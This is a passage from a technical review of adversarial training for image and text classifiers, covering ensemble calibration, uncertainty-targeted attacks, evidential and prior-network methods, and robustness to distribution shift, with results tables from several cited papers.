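In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020), Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, again including Lakshminarayanan, found that data augmentation can make an ensemble's calibration worse. They trained deep ensembles of four wide networks with and without mixup, and with AugMix, which combines several random distortions of an image but keeps its label. They tested each ensemble on clean images and on 15 types of corruption at five intensities. The table gives accuracy and ECE in percent.

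| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 96.7 | 0.8 | 76.8 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, mixup | 97.1 | 6.2 | 83.3 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-10, AugMix | 97.4 | 0.6 | 89.5 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 82.7 | 2.1 | 54.1 | 13.8 |
| CIFAR-100, mixup | 83.9 | 9.4 | 61.0 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-100, AugMix | 84.2 | 5.1 | 68.2 | 6.7 |

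Mixup made the ensembles more accurate on clean images but increased their ECE about eightfold on CIFAR-10 and more than fourfold on CIFAR-100. Plots of confidence against accuracy confirmed that underconfidence was the cause, and that the ensembles were more underconfident than single networks trained with mixup. Other kinds of ensemble, including Monte Carlo dropout, had the same problem. Label smoothing also caused it, particularly when it took 20% or more of the probability away from the correct class.

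Wen and colleagues explain this as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. Soft labels train a network to make less confident predictions even on images whose labels are clear. In a single network, this can compensate for the lack of uncertainty about the model. An ensemble already represents that uncertainty through disagreement among its members, so it doesn't need the correction.

Their remedy applies mixup only to classes on which the model is currently overconfident. For deep ensembles, it reduced the clean ECE from 6.2% to 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.4% to 5.2% on CIFAR-100. Both values are still higher than the ECE of the ordinary ensembles.

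The comparison with adversarial training holds only in part, because FGSM examples keep their original labels, like the images that AugMix produces. Wen and colleagues conclude from their confidence plots that AugMix does not cause underconfidence, which would suggest that adversarial training does not either. However, those plots show a more efficient kind of ensemble with shared weights. In the deep ensembles, AugMix raised the clean ECE on CIFAR-100, so keeping the labels does not guarantee good calibration.

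But an attack moves images in a chosen direction rather than at random. In the two-site example, every label is either "cat" or "dog". For every 100 clean photographs at A, the attack with λ = 1 adds another 100 there, all labelled "dog": 90 come from B, and ten were already at A. The 200 labels at A are now 90 "cat" and 110 "dog". If the attack kept the same direction even after the cat probability fell below 0.5, the network would learn a probability of 0.45. If a random distortion instead moved half of the extra copies to the other site, 140 of the 200 labels at A would be "cat", giving a probability of 0.70.

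Conflicting hard labels thus have the same effect as one soft label, and an attack creates far more conflicts than a random distortion of the same size. If every image within ε of a training image belongs to the same class, the attack creates no conflicts. Adversarial training should therefore resemble mixup near class boundaries and at a large ε, and AugMix elsewhere. How often each case arises for an ensemble trained with a 1% FGSM step has to be measured, and neither the mixup experiments nor the benchmark analyses settle it.

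### Softer members under distribution shift

Defenders of softer predictions can point to the last column of the mixup table, where the mixup ensembles had a lower ECE than the ordinary ones on corrupted images for both datasets. Ordinary networks become overconfident as images move away from the training data, because their accuracy falls faster than their confidence. A model that starts out underconfident has some margin before it becomes overconfident. In the formula above, distribution shift makes u negative, and a larger starting u partly offsets this.

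Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested this on realistic shifts instead of artificial corruptions. Their eight classification tasks included mammograms from a new scanner, tissue samples with a different stain and photographs from wildlife cameras in new places. They built each ensemble by randomly picking three trained classifiers from a pool with several architectures.

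Some of these ensembles had members trained with label smoothing (s = 0.05) and entropy regularisation, which adds a reward for higher predictive entropy to the loss. Both methods discourage confidence. Without later calibration, these ensembles were better calibrated under shift than ensembles of ordinarily trained members on all eight tasks, by both ECE and the Brier score. On familiar test images, however, their ECE was worse on five tasks, including mammograms and chest X-rays.

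The result supports the idea that members with softer predictions help under shift, but Roschewitz and colleagues did not test adversarial training. Label smoothing reduces confidence by the same proportion on every training example, while adversarial training reduces it most on inputs where an attack can change the prediction, and the shifted images may not be close to those inputs. Their ensembles also mixed architectures, whereas the members of a deep ensemble usually share one.

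Temperature scaling can provide a similar margin with less computation. Roschewitz and colleagues compared scaling each member before averaging with scaling the averaged prediction. Scaling the members first gave a lower ECE under shift on all eight tasks, but scaling afterwards gave a lower ECE on familiar images on five of them.

This seems to contradict Wu and Gales's advice to calibrate the ensemble as a whole, but the two approaches suit different test images. Calibrated members produce an ensemble that is underconfident on familiar images, and under shift that underconfidence provides a useful margin against overconfidence. Calibrating the final prediction removes this margin. Wu and Gales's approach is therefore the better choice when the test images are expected to resemble the training images, while scaling the members first is better when the images are expected to come from a new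 scanner or hospital.

Neither piece of advice supports using adversarial training to calibrate an ensemble. Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that calibration doesn't require special training methods if training is followed by temperature scaling or a similar correction. Fitting a temperature to each member takes almost no compute and, unlike an FGSM step, uses held-out data to adjust the member's confidence.

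A single temperature below one can sharpen an adversarially trained ensemble that is underconfident on familiar images, but it also raises confidence on shifted images. This removes at least part of the margin against overconfidence that made the softer members attractive. An ensemble therefore cannot be credited with both its good calibration on familiar images after sharpening and its good calibration under shift before sharpening.

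### When miscalibration looks like robustness

Poor calibration can also distort the tests researchers use to decide whether adversarial training has worked. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed this with text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. Attacks on text replace words or characters and use the resulting changes in predicted probabilities to choose the next replacement. If a model's confidence is almost constant, whether close to 100% or close to an even split, the probabilities provide hardly any information for that choice.

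They trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then changed only its temperature. The table gives its average confidence on clean reviews and its accuracy under two attacks, all in percent. The last row gives the results for a model trained with PGD on the numerical representations of words.

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy, word attack | Accuracy, character attack |
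|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary, made extremely underconfident | 50.0 | 25.2 | 32.2 |
| Ordinary, made extremely overconfident | 100.0 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| PGD training | 97.6 | 26.7 | 26.1 |

Changing the temperature does not alter any predicted label, so every adversarial example that fools the ordinary model also fools the two rescaled models. The attacks failed to find many of these examples. Most of the apparent gain in robustness disappeared when Raina and colleagues let the attacker readjust the temperature before attacking.

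The larger illusions came from overconfidence, which a certain way of normalising gradients during adversarial training can accidentally cause. Underconfidence produced smaller illusions, and none against a third attack. In the last row of the table, PGD training left confidence on clean reviews almost unchanged, so adversarial training does not always make models underconfident. The underconfidence in the image benchmarks may therefore depend on the type of data and on how much of the input an attack can change.

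Measures of smoothness can be misleading in the same way. Dividing a network's logits by a large constant flattens all its predictions, so its probabilities change less within ε even though its decision boundary has not moved. Raina and colleagues recommend adjusting the temperature at test time in every evaluation of robustness. Here, that means adjusting an adversarially trained ensemble and an ordinary one to similar confidence before comparing them. Any remaining difference in smoothness cannot come from underconfidence alone.

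## The case for training against attacks on uncertainty itself

Some researchers accept adversarial training but object to the usual attacks, which raise the loss on the correct label. They argue that training on these attacks leaves the uncertainty estimate vulnerable.

If an attack on a photograph of a cat lowers the cat probability to 0.01, the loss is 4.6 whether the network gives dog 0.98 and horse 0.01 or splits the remaining 0.99 evenly between them. The entropy is 0.11 in the first case and 0.74 in the second. A system that declines to answer above an entropy of 0.5 would decline in the second case but answer "dog" in the first.

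Some attacks target a classifier's uncertainty rather than its label. An attacker can disable a system by raising its uncertainty on photographs it classifies correctly, so that it keeps declining to answer. An attacker can also lower an animal classifier's uncertainty on an image of a house number so that the classifier accepts it. Training on attacked images with their original labels doesn't directly protect against this second attack, because a house number has no correct label among cat, dog and horse.

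*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks often make a model more certain. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions such as "This is a photo of a dog". When Lu and colleagues changed CIFAR-10 pixel values by at most 1/255, about 0.4% of the range, CLIP's uncertainty tended to be lower on the attacked images than on the originals. They saw the same trend on several other datasets. An uncertainty threshold chosen on clean images would then let many attacked ones through.

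CLIP had no adversarial training, so this finding shows the danger but not whether ordinary adversarial training removes it. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) tested that on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attack swaps the probabilities of the two most likely classes, for example turning 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 into 0.2, 0.7, 0.1, which changes the label but not the entropy. It succeeded against adversarially trained networks, and the AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones fell to about 50%, which is chance. The attack could change pixel values by up to 30 out of 255, far more than the usual limit of 8, so the result is weak evidence about smaller changes.

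### Stay confident or report doubt?

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after its pixel values have changed by 1%, so one view is that a network should give the attacked photograph the same predictive distribution as the original. An attacker could then cause neither a wrong answer nor a refusal. The 2016 recipe fits this view because it trains on attacked images with their original labels.

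The case for training networks to be uncertain on attacked images is that networks often misclassify these images when the attack is strong. At an ε of 8/255, the best networks in the CIFAR-10 comparison below classify only about 56% of attacked images correctly. If a network gave high uncertainty on all attacked images, a system could pass them to a person, but an attacker could then force a refusal whenever he wanted.

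Whether it is better to answer or decline depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If declining carries a penalty of 1 and a wrong answer a penalty of c, answering every attacked image at 56% accuracy gives an average penalty of 0.44c, so declining is better once c exceeds 2.3. The penalty for misreading a medical scan is probably well above that, but the penalty for misfiling a holiday photograph is not.

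Ideally, a network would stay confident when an attack leaves its label unchanged and become uncertain when the attack changes it. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, by Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, states this aim, compares existing methods and proposes a new one. A network cannot check its own label, so any training method has to approach this aim indirectly.

### Scoring a classifier that can decline

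Sournac and colleagues compared six existing methods, each of which trains a single network:

- AT, the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues;
- TRADES, which trains on clean images and penalises any difference between the clean and attacked predictions;
- IKL-AT, which works like TRADES but uses a modified Kullback–Leibler divergence;
- AT-AWP and TRADES-AWP, which also perturb the network's weights during training so that it settles where the loss is flatter;
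- TRADES-EMFF, which combines evidence from several sets of image features.

They held the architecture, data augmentation and training budget fixed within each comparison and trained every network from three random starts. The tests used clean images, attacked images and 15 types of corruption at five intensities. The main attack, with an ε of 8/255, was AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks that needs no tuning.

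Their main score is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve. Suppose that 20 of 100 predictions are wrong. If a system declines the 50 most uncertain predictions and 4 of the 50 it accepts are wrong, its generalised risk is 4 out of 100, or 4%. AUGRC averages this risk as the share of accepted predictions rises from none to all, so lower is better. It works out as

AUGRC = e(1 − e)(1 − A) + e²/2,

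where e is the error rate and A is the AUROC, here the probability that a wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a correct one. With 20% errors, a perfect ranking gives an AUGRC of 2.0%, an AUROC of 0.85 gives 4.4%, and a useless ranking gives 10%. The score therefore rewards both accuracy and a good ranking. Sournac and colleagues prefer it to an older measure that reacts more strongly to rare, highly confident errors.

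The table gives results, as percentages, for a large network on CIFAR-10, averaged over four kinds of data augmentation. The last row shows the new method, EV-AT.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, attacked | Average accuracy | Average AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 84.5 | 51.6 | 3.2 | 12.5 | 68.05 | 7.85 |
| AT-AWP | 83.3 | 52.8 | 3.8 | 12.3 | 68.07 | 8.02 |
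| TRADES | 85.4 | 51.7 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 68.53 | 8.49 |
| TRADES-AWP | 85.5 | 55.1 | 3.6 | 11.8 | 70.29 | 7.68 |
| IKL-AT | 84.0 | 55.8 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 69.90 | 8.00 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 86.3 | 50.8 | 3.3 | 13.7 | 68.55 | 8.51 |
| EV-AT | 87.7 | 56.0 | 2.5 | 10.6 | 71.84 | 6.52 |

Sournac and colleagues give IKL-AT as an example of better accuracy without better uncertainty. It has a higher average accuracy than standard adversarial training (69.90% compared with 68.05%) but a worse average AUGRC (8.00 compared with 7.85). The difference in AUGRC is small, and it reverses under two of the four kinds of augmentation.

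It also comes entirely from clean images. On attacked images, IKL-AT has the better AUGRC because it makes fewer errors. The term e²/2 accounts for about 11.7 of the 12.5 points for standard training and 9.8 of the 11.8 for IKL-AT. The rest, which reflects the ranking, is 0.8 for standard training and 2.1 for IKL-AT. So IKL-AT ranks its errors worse under attack, with an AUROC of 91.6% compared with 96.7% for standard training, but its lower error rate outweighs the worse ranking. The benchmark supports the claim that accuracy and ranking can move in opposite directions, but it does not show that the more accurate networks are generally less reliable under attack.

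Even the better networks were of limited use to a system that has to avoid mistakes. With AugMix augmentation and a permitted risk of 5% on attacked images, such a system could accept only 26% of the predictions from TRADES-AWP, 23% from IKL-AT and 18% from TRADES-EMFF.

### Keeping the evidence steady

In evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), a network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible predictive distributions with one parameter α for each class. With parameters 7, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and horse, the average prediction is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Parameters of 70, 20 and 10 give the same average but represent more evidence, and the standard deviation of the cat probability falls from 0.14 to 0.05. So a single network can express something like the spread of an ensemble's predictions.

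Training repeats four operations:

1. For a clean image, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters α.
2. The clean loss is the NLL of the average prediction plus a penalty on evidence for wrong classes.
3. Starting from a random point within ε, PGD looks for the input whose log-parameters, η = log α, differ most from those of the clean image. This attack does not use the label.
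4. The weight update lowers the clean loss plus β times the same difference in log-parameters, with β = 20.

Sournac and colleagues use logarithms because the average prediction is the softmax of η, and because limiting the change in η also limits the change in the total evidence and the predicted probabilities. If no log-parameter changes by more than ρ, the total evidence changes by at most a factor of e^ρ and each predicted probability by at most a factor of e^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, the total evidence changes by at most about 11%, and a predicted probability of 0.70 for "cat" stays between 0.57 and 0.85.

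Limiting how much an attack can change the probabilities also limits how much it can change the entropy, which determines whether the system answers. With ten classes, moving 0.05 of the probability between classes changes the entropy by at most 0.31. If the clean entropy is further than that from the threshold, such an attack cannot change the decision to accept or decline. Training makes larger shifts less likely but does not rule them out.

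EV-AT is one of the methods designed to keep the clean prediction, and nothing in its loss rewards uncertainty on attacked images. Its errors still have high uncertainty, plausibly because an attack on a smooth network uses up most of the permitted change just to reach the decision boundary, where the probabilities are close to even.

EV-AT had the best average accuracy and AUGRC on CIFAR-10 under all four kinds of augmentation. It also beat IKL-AT, which the researchers considered the strongest baseline, against attacks of limited Euclidean length, lowering AUGRC from 3.56 to 2.49. On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset, it lowered AUGRC from 25.9 to 24.3 with one kind of augmentation and from 26.9 to 25.2 with another. The exception was CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, where IKL-AT had higher average accuracy (47.9% compared with 46.9%) and lower AUGRC (17.5 compared with 18.0).

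The extra compute is modest. An epoch took 363 seconds, compared with 354 for IKL-AT and 545 for TRADES-AWP. Prediction still needs one pass through one network.

### What the ablations say about the target

To find out which parts of EV-AT matter, Sournac and colleagues changed them one at a time on CIFAR-10 with AugMix augmentation.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Average AUGRC (%) |
|---|---|---|
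| Full EV-AT | 71.51 | 6.67 |
| Attack raises the loss on the label instead | 71.26 | 6.38 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy as the clean loss | 69.56 | 7.88 |
| No weight perturbation | 68.46 | 8.21 |
| Alignment of α instead of log α | 67.32 | 10.26 |
| Alignment of the average prediction | 64.64 | 10.43 |
| No alignment | 20.11 | 37.67 |

The second row counts against the view that attacks should target uncertainty. Training with an ordinary attack on the label gave a lower AUGRC than training with the attack on the evidence, and almost the same accuracy. Its AUROC on attacked images was 98.4%, compared with 95.9% for the attack on the evidence. What the network learns to keep steady seems to matter much more than how the training attack finds its inputs. For the 2016 recipe, this would suggest keeping FGSM and changing the loss on the attacked input.

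Another part of the improvement comes from weight perturbation, which has little to do with uncertainty and which some of the baselines also use. Without it, EV-AT had an AUGRC of 8.21, worse than the 7.93 of standard adversarial training under the same augmentation. The fairest comparisons are therefore with TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT, which both use weight perturbation.

The size of EV-AT's lead also depends on the attack and the uncertainty score. When Sournac and colleagues used predictive entropy for every method and attacked with 100 steps of PGD, EV-AT's average AUGRC with Cutout augmentation was 7.99, and TRADES-AWP came second with 8.49. The gap was wider in the main comparison, 6.53 to 7.37. EV-AT's clean score was also worse in the entropy test, 2.85 instead of 2.64, while the baselines' clean scores were the same in both, so the main comparison must have used a different uncertainty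 score for EV-AT than for the others.

PGD caused fewer errors than AutoAttack but worsened AUGRC for every method. For standard adversarial training with Cutout, AUGRC was 12.2 under AutoAttack and 15.5 under PGD. A likely reason is that AutoAttack usually returns the original image when it cannot change the predicted label. The model then makes its correct predictions on clean images with high confidence, so they are easy to separate from the errors. AutoAttack is therefore a weaker test of uncertainty than PGD, even though it is a stronger test of accuracy.

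Lu and colleagues' remedy for CLIP uses the same principle as EV-AT. They treat CLIP's similarity scores as Dirichlet evidence and fine-tune its image network on attacked images, penalizing any difference between the attacked and clean Dirichlet distributions. The table gives average accuracy over 16 datasets, with attacks of at most 1/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
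|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.5 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned on attacked images only | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| Also aligning predicted probabilities | 45.0 | 29.1 |
| Also aligning Dirichlet distributions | 54.2 | 30.6 |

Aligning the evidence prevented about half of the loss in clean accuracy caused by fine-tuning on attacks alone. Against a stronger attack of 2/255, the model also had a lower ECE than the other fine-tuned versions. But alignment lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 11.4% to 2.3% on satellite images and from 46.8% to 29.5% on tissue samples. Lu and colleagues explain that these images are far from those CLIP learned from, so there is little worth preserving in its clean predictions. Any method that keeps an attacked prediction close to the clean one has this weakness, because it also preserves the clean prediction's mistakes.

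### Training for doubt at attacked points

Prior networks also output a Dirichlet distribution, but training gives each image a target distribution directly. The target parameter is β + 1 for the correct class and 1 for every other class. Malinin and Gales give β = 100 as an example for clean images and β = 1 for attacked ones. With ten classes, the correct label then has an average probability of 0.92 on a clean image. On an attacked image, it has 0.18 and each wrong label has 0.09, so the network should still predict the correct class but with very little confidence.

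This required a change to the loss. Earlier prior networks minimised the KL divergence from the target distribution to the network's, and Malinin and Gales reverse the direction. The difference matters when similar-looking photographs have different labels. Suppose that 60% of them show cats and 40% dogs, with horse as a third class. The original loss trains the network towards a mixture of two distributions, one concentrated on cat and the other on dog. A single Dirichlet distribution can only cover both by spreading out, so the network responds to ambiguous photographs as it would to unfamiliar ones.

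The reversed loss averages the parameters instead, which gives 61 for cat, 41 for dog and 1 for horse. The average prediction is 0.59, 0.40, 0.01, and the parameters are large enough to indicate confidence that the photograph is ambiguous. On CIFAR-10, reversing the divergence cut the error rate of prior networks from 14.7% to 7.5%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network and 6.6% for an ensemble of five.

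Malinin and Gales trained with one-step FGSM attacks and tested with up to 1,000 steps of the stronger attack that swaps the top two probabilities. They measured a joint success rate, which combines changing the label with escaping detection and is at most 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the rate reached 0.5 against undefended networks, adversarially trained networks and Monte Carlo dropout, while it was still 0.25 against the prior network. The prior network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100. Attacks built on an otherwise identical network with a different random start failed entirely against prior networks on both datasets.

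These results show that training a network to express doubt makes it much harder to fool without detection, but they don't show that fooling it becomes impossible. They also don't measure how often the network would reject attacked images that it had classified correctly, because the detection scores count only successful attacks.

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) applies the same idea without a Dirichlet distribution. It trains an ordinary classifier to have low confidence on attacked images and beyond them, so that a system can reject attacks with a simple confidence threshold. Accuracy was also better than with standard adversarial training, plausibly because the network no longer has to classify every attacked image confidently. Qin and colleagues found that, despite its name, the method did not improve calibration on clean images.

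### Raising disagreement away from the data

Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, are the only researchers in this group to train an ensemble against attacks on its own uncertainty. They want to detect inputs from unknown classes. They use disagreement between predictions to flag these inputs because earlier work found it much better for this than total predictive entropy.

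The ensemble has five networks, each with dropout switched on for ten passes at test time, so every image gets 50 predictions. If U(x) is their disagreement, the attack is

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓU(x)).

This is FGSM with a different target, and the minus sign makes it lower the disagreement. Training draws ε at random between 0 and a maximum of 0.02 and minimises the NLL on clean images plus

5 · [ (U(x′) − U(x))/log K − ε/0.02 ]²,

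where K is the number of classes. The penalty is zero when disagreement rises in proportion to the size of the change. With ten classes and ε = 0.005, the target is a quarter of log 10, a rise of 0.58. If disagreement rises by only 0.10, the penalty is 0.21.

This is close to the opposite of local smoothness. At an ε of 0.01, the default in the 2016 recipe, disagreement should rise by 1.15, half the largest possible entropy for ten classes. Combining the recipe with this penalty makes little sense, because they train an ensemble towards opposite behaviour in the same small neighbourhood.

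Everett and colleagues compared three ways to train the ensemble: ordinary training, training on a mixture of clean and FGSM examples as in the 2016 recipe, and their own method. Because they were interested in systems that can tolerate few false alarms, they used a partial AUC that considers only thresholds at which the system flags at most 1% of familiar images by mistake. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A score of 0.75 means the system detects about half of the unknown images, averaged over those thresholds.

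| Familiar images | Unknown images | Ordinary | FGSM | Uncertainty attack | Ordinary, attacked | FGSM, attacked | Uncertainty attack, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | Clothing | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Digits | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
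| House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Adaptiope photographs | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

In the last three columns, the unknown images have been altered by an attack that lowers disagreement between ensemble members. This attack reduced the ordinary and FGSM-trained ensembles to near chance on most pairs, so training against attacks on the label barely protected this kind of uncertainty. This result supports the complaint about the original target more directly than any of the single-network results do.

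On clean unknown images, the new method made a large difference for digits and house numbers and a small one for ImageNet. It also detected pure random noise much more reliably, with the score rising from 0.53 to 1.00 on MNIST and from 0.67 to 0.91 on ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the unknown class, ordinary training scored higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.68.

Everett and colleagues also report an ordinary "deep ensemble", which did very badly, scoring 0.55 on digits against clothing and 0.50 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. This was the FGSM-trained ensemble with dropout switched off at test time. Its random ε averaged 0.01, so it resembles the 2016 recipe more closely than anything else in these studies. The comparison includes no ensemble with neither dropout nor adversarial training, so it cannot show which of the two changes caused the low scores.

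The training has substantial drawbacks. The attack depends on the disagreement between all five networks, so the ensemble loses the practical advantage of training each network separately. On CIFAR-10, training took 2.8 GPU-hours instead of 1.25, and on ImageNet 39 instead of 14, with the work split over four processors. Accuracy on familiar images fell by 5% on CIFAR-10, 7% on ImageNet, and no more than 2% on the other datasets. The CIFAR-10 ensemble also got worse at detecting clean images of house numbers as unfamiliar.

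One result in the table casts doubt on the apparent robustness. For CIFAR-10, the new method's score rose from 0.68 to 0.84 when the researchers attacked the house numbers, so an attack meant to hide unknown images made them easier to detect. Training rewards higher disagreement along the direction of this one-step attack, so the ensemble may have learnt to make the gradient misleading, as networks trained with FGSM sometimes do. An attack with several steps might then still find inputs with low disagreement. Everett and colleagues note that their attack is easy to repeat in this way but leave the test to later work.

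### Attacks that training did not anticipate

An objection to all of these methods is that they require guessing what the attacker will do. Ordinary adversarial training also requires guessing the size and shape of the change to the input, but an attacker who targets uncertainty can also choose whether to raise it, lower it, or keep it fixed while changing the label. Training against one of these attacks may not protect against the others.

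The evidence on unfamiliar attacks is uneven. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that they tested only attacks that limit the change to each coordinate. Sournac and colleagues also used attacks that limit the change's Euclidean length. But AutoAttack and PGD are both designed to change the predicted label, so that benchmark didn't directly test attacks meant to make EV-AT's wrong predictions look certain. Such a test would be simple to add and is the obvious one for a method designed to protect uncertainty.

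*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* offers the best answer to the objection. The training used only attacks that limit the change to each coordinate, but robustness also improved against larger changes of that kind, against attacks with other limits, and against attacks that alter only the border of an image. The evaluation used seven attacks, adapted to maximise the network's confidence, with up to 50 random restarts and 5,000 steps, and counted the worst result for each image. Low confidence therefore seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks better than a correct label does. This makes sense, because a network can be uncertain about a strange input without knowing what it shows.

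The same property could be a weakness against an attacker who wants refusals, because a classifier that becomes uncertain about every attacked image will decline to classify whenever someone attacks it. The risk may be greatest for the ensemble of Everett and colleagues, which is trained to make disagreement rise sharply within 2% of the pixel range. Reversing the sign of their attack would raise disagreement on familiar photographs, and a slight change to each might be enough to cause constant false alarms. They tested attacks only on unknown images, so their results do not show how easily this happens.

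## Whether smoothness near the training data helps on unfamiliar inputs

Adversarial attacks stay close to familiar images, whether they target the predicted label or the uncertainty estimate. Blurred photographs and images of unknown classes usually lie much further from the training data, where adversarial training doesn't directly constrain the predictions, so any benefit on these images has to be a side effect.

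### Distances between images

At the default ε of 1%, a perturbed CIFAR-10 image differs from the original by at most 0.01 in each of its 3,072 pixel values. The table compares this with larger changes, using the root-mean-square change per pixel value. The last row is based on an assumed root-mean-square difference of 0.3 between two unrelated photographs.

| Change to the image | Change per pixel value | Euclidean length |
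|---|---|---|
| FGSM step at the default ε | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.8 |
| Brightening every pixel value by 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Switching to an unrelated photograph | 0.3 | 16.6 |

Mild noise moves an image about five times as far as the attack does, and an unrelated photograph is about thirty times as far away. Most new photographs of cats are also about that far from the training images, since they rarely match one pixel by pixel. So even on ordinary test images, the benefit of adversarial training depends on smoothness extending beyond the neighbourhoods where training enforces it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured a rise in gradient norms on test images, which shows that smoothness can fail to extend that far.

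The bound on a label's log-probability also becomes useless far from the training input. In the earlier example, a cat probability of 0.70 could change by a factor of at most e^0.05 within ε of the photograph. Even if the slope stayed that shallow much further out, which training does not ensure, brightening the photograph by 0.1 could take the probability anywhere between 0.42 and 1. A change of 0.3 in every pixel value would widen that range to between 0.16 and 1.

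Smoothness near the training data helps on a blurred or noisy photograph only if the network is fairly flat along the whole path from the clean image to the altered one. This is possible because a network uses the same weights for every input. If training makes it insensitive to faint pixel patterns around the training images, it may be insensitive to them elsewhere too. Croce and colleagues found that, for a fixed architecture, robust networks were significantly smoother than ordinary ones in both their intermediate layers and their outputs. This suggests that strong adversarial training changes the features a network computes, and the network uses those features on unfamiliar images too.

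For unknown classes, confidence has to fall as the input moves away from the training data, and smoothness can slow that fall. In the earlier logistic example, the logit drops from 3 to 0 if every input moves by 0.3 against the sign of its weight. If training halved the weights while the bias kept the logit at 3, the same move would leave the logit at 1.5 and the confidence at 0.82 instead of 0.5. A smooth network is therefore uncertain about a house number only if something in its training makes it uncertain.

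### Confidence far from the data

Most image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) shows that such networks can become more and more confident as an input moves very far from the training data.

The argument has three steps:

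1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.
2. A straight line that runs outwards from the origin crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays in one region for good.
3. In that last region, the gap between the largest logit and the next grows in proportion to the distance, unless the two have the same slope along the line. The confidence therefore approaches 1.

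Suppose that a classifier has two classes and that the gap between their logits is 0.5 + 0.2t at distance t from the training data. Its confidence is 0.62 at t = 0, 0.92 at t = 10 and 0.99 at t = 20. If adversarial training halved the slope to 0.1, the confidence would reach 0.92 at t = 20 instead of t = 10, but it would still approach 1 as t increased.

Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not determine how confident a classifier will be about a photograph of a house number. It applies more directly to tables of measurements, where a faulty sensor might report a temperature of 4,000 degrees. The theorem shows that a ReLU network does not automatically become uncertain when an input is strange enough.

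Hein and colleagues propose training the network to have low confidence around noise inputs. An attack searches near a noise image for the point where the network is most confident, and training lowers the confidence there. This resembles adversarial training, but it searches around noise instead of training examples, and the target is uncertainty instead of the correct label. It trains directly for uncertainty away from the training data, which local smoothness does not ensure. The method still covers only inputs that resemble the chosen noise, and the network remains piecewise linear, so its confidence can approach 1 far enough from the data.

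### Accuracy on corrupted and resampled photographs

Distribution shift is the more favourable case for adversarial training, because the labels stay the same and many altered images lie only moderately far from the training data. Croce and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks in their collection on three kinds of shift: common corruptions such as noise and blur, a new test set meant to match the original, and photographs from a different source. Networks that were more accurate under attack also tended to be more accurate on all three.

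Part of this correlation may have little to do with smoothness. As the researchers note, networks that resist attacks better are often also more accurate on clean images, and a generally better classifier should do better on shifted images too. Stronger evidence comes from corrupted images, on which robust networks tended to do significantly better than ordinary ones, even though robustness usually lowers accuracy on clean images. The improvement was clearest for networks trained against attacks of limited Euclidean length.

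Other experiments have found that adversarial training can hurt performance on unfamiliar inputs. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that adversarial training with a limit on how much each pixel can change can strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs, especially under fog and low contrast. Adversarially trained networks also did worse on corrupted handwritten digits. A variant that uses universal perturbations, which apply the same change to many images, slightly raised average accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs but severely reduced accuracy on some corruptions.

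Adversarially trained networks plausibly struggle with fog and low contrast because both shrink the differences between pixels. Suppose the edge of a cat's ear differs from the background by 0.05. If fog reduces contrast to 40%, the difference falls to 0.02. A network trained with an ε of 8/255, or 0.031, has learnt to give little weight to differences that small, because an attacker could have produced them. With an ε of 0.01, the faded difference would still be larger than anything the attack could add. Noise is less of a problem because ignoring small differences between pixels helps the network handle it.

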